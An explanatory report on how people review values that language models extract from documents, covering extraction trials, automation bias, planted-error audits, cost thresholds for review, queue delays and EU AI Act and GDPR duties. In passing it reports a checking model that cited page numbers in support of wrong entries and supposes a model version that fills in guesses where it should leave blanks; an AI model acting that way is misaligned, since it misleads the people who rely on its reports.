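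Larger models may do better on categories, but interpretation probably remains less dependable. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had four newer models answer 44 questions about one published paper. The models' answers were less similar on questions about why the researchers had done something than on questions about what they had done, though this comparison measures agreement between models rather than accuracy.

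### Trials of assisted data extraction

The best evidence on people who correct a model's draft comes from systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a medical question. People already copy data from papers into fixed fields for these reviews, so researchers can compare the usual method with a model-assisted one.

The largest comparison is by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. It covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six reviews that were under way. In one group, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the other group people did all the work. The adjudicators who scored the results didn't know which method had produced them.

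| | Claude, then a person (%) | People only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Items extracted correctly | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Available data found | 89.4 | 86.5 |
| Returned values that were right | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Items with a major error | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. Nearly everything either group returned was correct, but both groups missed more than a tenth of the available data. Such omissions matter for a pipeline that leaves fields blank, because someone checking a list of values has little reason to look for one that isn't on it.

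The trial supports the assisted method as a whole, but final accuracy is weak evidence of how carefully reviewers checked the drafts. A result of 91% could come from a poor draft and a careful reviewer, or from a good draft that the reviewer barely read. The newest model in the trial was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* is a June 2026 protocol for another such comparison.

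In a more recent but very small randomised trial from Japan, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five experienced reviewers completed 20 tasks on papers about mpox, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. The tasks took 27.5 minutes on average with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjustment for the reviewer and the paper, the summary saved 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3, so the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, so there were no errors to analyse. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, the same cut-off as in the Veterans Affairs script.

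Other studies also report time savings. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction with human review took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand.

Human readers also make mistakes. In *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025), people got 86.7% of 602 data points right and the commercial tool Elicit got 81.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The research assistant's 98.4% on ultrasound reports may therefore overstate how well people do on documents that require more searching.

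### How many wrong answers people rejected

Researchers can count the errors that reviewers miss only if they know where the errors are, so Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) planted errors for their study, *To Believe or Not To Believe*. The team, at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong but plausible, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland.

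One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers accepted (%) |
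|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 74 | 91 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1 | 81 | 84 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 40 | 98 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because someone who accepts every answer already scores 70%. But in the group with explanations, about 21% of the answers people accepted were wrong, compared with 11% for the full article and 9% for the passages. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so a clinic could not have identified the failing screen by asking its reviewers how sure they felt.

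The explanations in this test were unusually one-sided. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. A model with neutral instructions might have exposed more errors. Still, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on question answering. When the model's answer was wrong, people did best if they saw sources and no explanation.

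Other features of the test probably made the reviewers look better than they would at work. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had hardly used the supporting material, and a tired employee may not open it. Errors were also far more common than in the output of a good extractor. However, the participants had no stake in the data, and a bookkeeper who is accountable for a wrong payment may be more careful.

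The kind of field mattered too. For short answers such as a location, people were about as accurate with any of the three kinds of support. For lists and summaries, they judged more accurately with the full article than with the explanation, and tended to do better with it than with the passages. A reviewer can therefore probably check an invoice total from just the line that states it, but may need the whole contract to check its termination conditions.

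### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on it from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attribute the bias to how people divide their attention. The problem is therefore not simply laziness, since a person with forty invoices to check has to ration their attention.

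People can also look carefully at the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or defective with no visible sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. The clinic's reviewer would make a similar mistake if she confirmed 2 April because it is a real date and falls after the invoice date.

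Errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer. Researchers have documented this "prevalence effect" in searches for objects in images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the same problem in medical labelling, where people looking for rare abnormal blood cells tend to answer "no" too often. Adding people doesn't necessarily help, because everyone who sees the same run of normal cells develops the same tendency.

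If the effect carries over to documents, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the extractor improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when 30 of every 100 values are wrong, so she misses 6. If a better extractor got only 2 of every 100 wrong, she would miss fewer errors even if she caught none. But the review would then add nothing, and the organisation would still be paying for it and relying on it. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how well people check extracted fields at an error rate of 1% or 2%, the rate a well-run pipeline produces.

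### Showing the source and hiding the value

The experiments by Irons and colleagues, and by others, support placing the source passage beside the value. How the screen presents the passage also matters. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people used source passages to validate a model's answers. They found long passages hard to interpret, and one said that highlighting sentences and linking them to each part of the answer helped a lot.

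Highlighting can also make people judge too quickly. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged a model's answers to mathematics and reading questions. They took almost 25% less time when the answers had highlights linking them to facts in the question. With these highlights, they judged 84.5% of the right answers correctly but only 54.8% of the wrong ones, which is close to chance. On an invoice, a highlight chosen by the extractor can also direct the reviewer to the wrong place. If the model took the date from the footer, the reviewer sees a legible date there and may never look at the top of the page. The safer design shows the highlight on the full page and also marks any other dates or amounts, but nobody appears to have tested it.

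A stronger safeguard is to hide the proposed value until the reviewer has read the source. For the smudged total, the clinic's software would show the invoice with an empty box. The reviewer types €1,840.00, the software compares it with the model's €1,340.00, and because the two differ, she checks both against the invoice. The comparison would also catch reviewer mistakes like the typing errors and forgotten measurements in the ultrasound study.

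The evidence for this design comes from AI-assisted decisions outside document extraction. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Some researchers already extract data in this order. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a systematic review, two people finished their own extraction before they consulted Claude's. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used GPT-4 only to check comparisons that people had already extracted, and a person settled every disagreement. Neither project compared this order with the reverse.

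The method loses most of the time the model could save, since the reviewer does the whole extraction herself. It suits a total or an account number, which takes seconds to type. It is hardly practical for a two-page summary of contract terms, where showing the reviewer the passages first and the summary afterwards may be a reasonable compromise.

### Planted errors, second reviewers and written reasons

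An organisation can measure its reviewers the way Irons and colleagues did. It changes a few correct values to plausible wrong ones, puts them in the review queue and counts how many a reviewer corrects. If she catches 12 of 20, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If she also corrected 30 real errors in the same period, dividing by her catch rate gives an estimated total of 30 / 0.6 = 50, so she probably missed about 20.

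This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Past mistakes by the clinic's own extractor make better test items than random digits. The software must also restore the correct values before anything reaches the accounts, and it should block posting if it can't confirm that it has.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more attentive, because reviewers would encounter errors more often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* makes the point that an organisation can change how common rare cases seem to its labellers without changing their true frequency. The idea is plausible for document review but seems untested there. It could backfire if staff come to see the planted errors as a trap and reject correct values to be safe.

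The traditional safeguard for critical fields is a second reviewer. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, makes independent extraction by two people mandatory for outcome data and "highly desirable" for study characteristics. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. If the second misses half of the errors the first missed, perhaps because the same smudge misleads them both, both will miss 10%. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer, because it would become another suggestion to confirm.

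A language model seems a poor substitute for the second person, at least on older evidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it against the sources. The model found one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells made wrong by swapping columns or rows, and it cited page numbers to support the wrong entries.

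There is even less direct evidence for requiring a reason for every correction. Reasons clearly help the people who run the pipeline. Corrections marked "wrong date chosen" and "digit misread" call for different repairs, and the three loan reviewers' written reasons showed how few of their judgements rested on an actual edit. The effect on the reviewer is less certain. If correcting a value requires an explanation and accepting it takes one click, the form gives reviewers an incentive to accept. The clinic could balance this by asking its reviewer to click on the supporting text whenever she accepts a critical value.

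### Low-confidence labels and the fields without one

A label such as "low confidence" makes a reviewer look harder at a field, as long as the label is usually warranted. Irons and colleagues cite research in which hedged wording in an AI system's answers lowered people's trust and raised their accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures from company accounts and looked up more of them when the instructions stated a higher error rate. According to the paper, this result is not direct evidence about people.

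But *Trusting the Tool* points out that false alarms can lead people to disregard an aid altogether. If nine out of ten labelled fields are correct, the clinic's reviewer will probably learn to confirm them quickly. A specific reason, such as "two dates on this page", may work better than a score because she then knows what to check. This also needs testing on documents.

In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) describe a review screen for endometriosis reports that omits confidence scores, which they argue would force users to keep evaluating the model's uncertainty. The screen instead requires a person to review five fields that need clinical judgement, with the evidence highlighted in the original report. Review is optional for more than 150 other fields. The choice reflects interviews with two research assistants, who trusted extracted numbers but doubted interpretations.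 Feedback from a workshop with four experts included a preference for blanks over unsupported values and a worry that highlights would encourage skimming. The workshop didn't measure how many errors anyone caught.

*EndoExtract* describes the optional fields as quantitative, but only 8 of the 185 fields in the companion study were dates or numbers. If the two schemas are similar, most of the unreviewed fields are categories, the type on which the same model did worst. With about 26 wrong fields per report, a perfect review of five fields would still leave at least 21 errors.

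People tend to miss problems that an automated aid did not flag, so leaving a field unlabelled makes reviewers more likely to miss an error in it. The size of this effect in document extraction is unknown. Measuring it would require experiments that count errors in both labelled and unlabelled fields.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payments in the US food assistance programme and found that more jurisdictions reached their target when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The simulation assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions reached their target with review of flagged cases alone, and 27 did with ordinary reviews as well. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. These results depend on the assumed rates,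 including the reviewers' correction rate, the quantity that document pipelines most often leave unmeasured.

The clinic can apply the same idea by adding its existing audit sample of randomly chosen accepted fields to the ordinary review queue, without marking which fields the pipeline flagged as uncertain. The reviewer then can't take a missing label as a sign that somebody has already checked the value.

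## What does failing closed cost, and what does it do for oversight?

Sending a field to a reviewer always costs money, but it prevents an error only if the value is wrong and the reviewer notices. An organisation can work out which fields are worth reviewing from four numbers: the chance of an error, the cost of an error, the cost of a review and the share of errors that reviewers catch. It also has to consider the effects of delay, which often fall on a loan applicant or benefit claimant and don't appear in its accounts. In return, it gets records that show when the pipeline has gone wrong. EU law will soon require such records for some uses of extracted data.

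### When a review pays for itself

The basic rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best way for a pattern recognition system to decline doubtful cases. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule, if the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the system should decline when the probability that its best answer is correct is at most 1 − *c*. Below that point, answering carries a higher average penalty than declining.

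In a document pipeline, declining usually means paying a person who may miss the error. Let *q* be the probability that a value is correct, *L* the cost of an error, *h* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *c* the price of a review. Accepting the value costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c* plus the errors that reviewers miss, (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)*L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

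(1 − *q*) × *L* × *h* > *c*,  or  *q* < 1 − *c* / (*hL*).

Suppose a review costs $0.50, an error costs $25 and reviewers catch 70% of errors. Then *c* / (*hL*) is 0.50 / 17.50, or 2.9%, and the organisation should review every value with a confidence below about 97.1%. At a confidence of 95%, a review prevents about $0.88 of expected loss for $0.50. At 99%, it prevents about $0.18, which is less than the review costs.

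The threshold depends heavily on the field:

| Cost of an error | Review below, if reviewers catch 70% | Review below, if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (misspelt name) | 64.3% | 37.5% |
| $25 (wrong due date) | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| $2,000 (wrong bank account) | 99.96% | 99.94% |

Worse reviewers justify a lower threshold because each review catches fewer errors. Lowering it saves money on reviews but leaves the errors in place, so it usually makes more sense to improve the review screen first.

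Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule that also allows for reviewers' mistakes. Under this rule, a field is reviewed when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. This *r* is easy to confuse with the share of errors that reviewers miss. Entering that share, 30%, as *r* would lower the threshold from 97.1% to 68%, although at a confidence of 97.1% reviewers miss errors in only 0.9% of all fields. If reviewers also replace 1% of correct values with wrong ones, the threshold in the example falls to 95.8%.

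All of this depends on calibrated scores. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates, as they are in every extraction system. VERDICT's scores, for instance, were too high on unfamiliar shareholder notices. An organisation should therefore apply the rule to error rates it has measured for each range of scores.

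A check that catches only a small share of errors can still be worth its price if errors are common. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so the 100 checks stopped seven bad plans. At the prices above, stopping those seven would save $175 for $50 of checking. If only two of the 100 plans were invalid, the same catch rate would save about $8, and checking would still cost $50. Reviewing everything therefore becomes harder to justify as extractors improve.

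### The workload for 10,000 documents

Suppose a lender processes 10,000 documents with 20 fields each, or 200,000 fields, and each review takes one minute. For the last row, suppose also that doubtful fields are spread independently across the documents.

| | 95% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fields sent to people | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost of review | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Hours of review | 167 | 1,000 |
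| Documents that nobody has to open | 3,585 | 8 |

Even at 95% coverage, almost two thirds of the documents would need a person if fields were withheld independently. In practice, a bad scan spoils several fields at once, so more documents would pass without review. At the extreme, all 10,000 withheld fields could come from 500 documents. The lender therefore can't tell from a vendor's field coverage figure how many applications will wait for a person.

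The lender also has to weigh the savings from additional reviews against their own cost. If the 10,000 most doubtful fields contain 2,000 errors and the next 50,000 contain 1,000, reviewers who catch 70% of errors will find 1,400 in the first group and 700 in the second. Reviewing the first group saves $35,000 and costs $5,000, while reviewing the second saves $17,500 and costs $25,000. Reviewing all 60,000 fields still saves $22,500 after costs, but the lender would be $7,500 better off stopping after the first 10,000.

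Published systems send quite different shares of their output to human reviewers. Gosmar and Zenezini report that their invoice pipeline sends 15% of documents to review, which takes about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with 120 seconds for manual processing. Their headline "automation rate" of 97% is the share of documents that stayed in the pipeline, including those a reviewer corrected. For 100,000 invoices a year, 15,000 reviews of 45 seconds would take about 188 hours, but they budget five full-time employees for this work. They attribute their staffing figures partly to overhead beyond handling documents, but the projected 70% saving in staff still doesn't follow from the measured review times. Gosmar also works for Tesisquare, the company whose engineers built the system.

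*GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns companies' data-labelling guidelines into structured rules, and then into instructions and other working documents. A language model scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as clarity and completeness. The system approves a rule if every score is at least 4, rejects it if any score is 1, and otherwise sends it to a person. It also sends a person every rule that the model inferred rather than found in the guidelines.

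The system sent 1,114 of 3,896 rules (28.6%) to people for review. It then produced 812 working documents from the rules, sent 52.0% of those documents to people and rejected another 18.2%, so the review rate at the extraction stage is a poor measure of the total work. Dalmia and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same English documents they report on, so the shares may differ elsewhere. None of these percentages should be compared directly, because they count different things. If every invoice had 20 fields and each flagged invoice had only one doubtful field, a review rate of 15% of documents would be less than 1% of fields.

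### Delays for people who need a decision

Jin and colleagues call a correct value sent to review "only a small efficiency cost". That may be true for a bank's invoices, but a benefit claimant could miss a rent payment while her correctly read income waits in a queue. Queues also grow quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. If fields arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a reviewer who can handle μ fields an hour and receives λ keeps each field for an average of

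1 / (μ − λ) hours.

If human reviewers can check 60 fields an hour, a field takes an average of 5 minutes to get through review, including waiting time, when 48 arrive each hour and 20 minutes when 57 arrive. If more than 60 arrive each hour, the backlog grows without limit.

The cost rule should include the delay. If waiting costs the applicant $5, the total cost of a review rises to $5.50 and the threshold in the first example falls from 97.1% to 68.6%. But if a wrong income would also cost her $500 in lost benefits, the threshold rises to 98.4%, even with the delay included. The rule should therefore count both of her costs, which can lead to more review or less.

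An office can shorten the wait by holding only the decisions that depend on the doubtful field, reviewing urgent cases first and setting a deadline for each case. It shouldn't quietly lower the threshold when the queue gets long, because the pipeline then fails open without anyone deciding that it should. Lonkar proposes choosing the threshold under two limits, one on errors and one on the reviewers' capacity. If no threshold meets both, the system does not qualify for automatic processing.

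### Unequal effects of blanks

Some people's documents will probably produce more blanks than others'. Suppose a benefits office receives 9,000 printed forms and 1,000 handwritten ones, and its pipeline sends 5% of the printed forms and 40% of the handwritten ones to reviewers. The overall review rate is only 8.5%, but handwritten forms make up 47% of the review queue despite being 10% of submissions. Forms in a language that the extractor reads badly could be overrepresented in the same way.

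There seems to be little published evidence on the size of this gap in current extraction systems. Lonkar asks for separate results by language, script, handwriting and scan quality, but provides no measurements.

Failing open wouldn't treat these applicants more fairly. Their forms would move faster but contain more wrong values, and neither the applicants nor the office would know which values were wrong. Loosening the threshold for handwritten forms would have the same effects, to a lesser degree. The office can instead reserve reviewers' time for these forms, hire people who read the languages concerned and offer a form that software reads more easily. It should publish coverage and error rates for each group, since an overall average hides the differences between groups.

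### Careless approval and misleading blanks

Reviewers may start to approve everything, and some systems could make this automation bias worse by learning from the approvals. GUIDE records each unedited approval as evidence that its automatic scoring was right, to reduce the reviewers' workload over time. If a tired reviewer approves fifty rules without reading them, the system counts fifty confirmations and may send her fewer doubtful rules in future.

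Lonkar suggests counting four outcomes of review: errors the reviewer corrected, errors she accepted, correct values she changed, and cases she passed on because nobody could settle them. Good and bad approvals look the same in a log of clicks, so the organisation also needs planted errors or a second check of some reviewed fields. An approval should count as evidence about the extractor only if the reviewer's catch rate is known. If that rate has dropped to 10%, the cost rule justifies reviewing only fields with confidence below 80%, and reviewing most of the queue wastes money.

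Blanks can mislead too, as when the Veterans Affairs script treated missing information about ceiling lifts as a reason to cancel their maintenance. They can also distort statistics. If payslips from people with irregular work are harder to read, a lender that averages only the incomes it has on file overrepresents applicants with steady jobs. Recording why each field is blank prevents the first problem, but to prevent the second, a report has to state how many values are missing from each group of applicants.

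### When failing open with a warning is defensible

Showing an unconfirmed value makes sense if no value would do more harm than the occasional wrong one. Lonkar gives the example of a date, which matters little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. A search tool can show its best reading of a faded date, since a mistake wastes a minute of the user's time. An emergency doctor may also be better off with an unconfirmed list of drugs from a scanned referral letter than with an empty screen, as long as she can see the letter and knows the list may be incomplete.

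Both users know that the value is unconfirmed and can check the source before they act. The warning has to stay with the value. If it is only a yellow cell in a spreadsheet, exporting the data to a text file deletes the colour and keeps the number. A separate field for unconfirmed values is safer, because programs that make payments or decisions can't use them by accident. The warning also has to reach a person, because models usually ignored such warnings in the tests by Dip and colleagues.

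Reversible actions are better candidates for passing with only a warning than final ones, but some are harder to reverse than they seem. If a benefits office pays an applicant a provisional amount while it checks her income, she gets help at once, but she may already have spent the money if the office later demands it back. A new bank account number for a supplier should never pass with only a warning, since a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

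### What the records show an overseer

Lonkar's framework, from November 2026, is the most detailed plan here for supervising such a pipeline. It is a proposal, with no deployment results or user study. The framework sends a document to review or quarantine if the output is invalid, evidence for a critical field is missing, a sum check fails, processing times out or the currency is unknown. The log records the versions of all software and rules, the reason for each routing decision and what the reviewer did.

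For the dental clinic's invoice 2291, the log would identify the file, the model, the prompt and the schema. It would show that the due date was null because the terms were elsewhere, which rule sent it to review, and when an employee entered 2 May. If the supplier later complained, the clinic could trace the date to a person and an agreement. The system built by Jin and colleagues can also show how much each signal, such as an unfamiliar page layout, raised or lowered the confidence score. A reviewer can use this to understand why she received the field, but not to determine whether the value is wrong.

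The reasons recorded for blank fields are more useful in aggregate. If blanks increase for one supplier, its invoice form has probably changed. An increase across all suppliers suggests a problem with the clinic's own scanner, schema or model. A sudden drop deserves just as much attention, because a new model version may be filling in guesses where it should leave blanks.

A high blank rate is weaker evidence of a problem when a supplier sends few invoices. A supplier with 100 invoices a month and a usual blank rate of 5% will rarely have more than about 10 blanks, so 14 is a reason to investigate. A supplier with 10 invoices a month at the same rate will have two or more blanks by chance in about 9% of months. Lonkar recommends that such alarms trigger a check of labelled samples, since a change in the inputs doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

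The clinic can also estimate the extractor's overall error rate by combining its random sample of accepted fields with the results from the review queue. Samani and Atkeson describe how to do this when the two groups are checked at different rates. Suppose the clinic checks all 300 withheld fields and finds 60 wrong, then checks a random 70 of its 700 accepted fields and finds 2 wrong. Each sampled field represents ten accepted fields, so the 2 errors represent about 20, and the estimated overall error rate is (60 + 20) / 1,000, or 8%. Pooling the checked fields without this weighting would give 62 / 370, or 17%, about twice as high.

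Confirming that errors are rare is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 account numbers is wrong, reviewers would need to make about 2,995 independent checks without finding an error, which would cost about $1,500 at $0.50 each.

Someone must also be able to act on the records. Lonkar's plan requires an organisation to decide before launch who is responsible for each alarm, how fast that person must respond and who may roll the system back to an earlier version. It also includes a switch that stops the system after a critical incident. At the clinic, a named bookkeeper could halt posting without asking the software vendor, while new invoices stay in the queue.

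*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes simpler controls in a working research pipeline. The software confirms which model is running before it extracts anything, and stops if the service is unavailable. When a physics paper uses a convention that has no approved conversion, the pipeline flags the paper for a person to review. It flagged 20 papers in its benchmark for this reason.

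### What EU law requires, and for which uses

The EU's AI Act makes logging and human oversight legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A pipeline that replaces doubtful values with guesses would make the oversight in Article 14 difficult, though these articles don't prescribe blank fields or a particular threshold.

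An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include creditworthiness, recruitment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a stricter rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the amendment left the core requirements unchanged.

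A system that only extracts data may fall outside the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk and, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example. But it reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as limiting the exemption to components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that processes application data, compares them with outside databases and decides whether someone may receive social benefits. A lender therefore can't assume that its payslip reader is exempt if the same system then scores applicants.

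Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whatever the risk category. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 2026 amendment didn't change this. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists three amended regulations, and the GDPR is not among them. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

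| Use of the extracted data | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does GDPR Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a company's invoice | Not a listed use | Normally no |
| Giving payslip figures to a loan officer | Possibly exempt | No, if the officer really decides |
| Scoring and refusing loan applicants automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding on benefits automatically | Yes | Yes, though a law may authorise it with safeguards |

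The second row depends on what the officer does. European data protection authorities expect her to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so clicking "confirm" on every case would not be enough. If a lender's software refuses every application with an empty income field, that refusal is also an automated decision, even though the extractor was right to leave the field blank.
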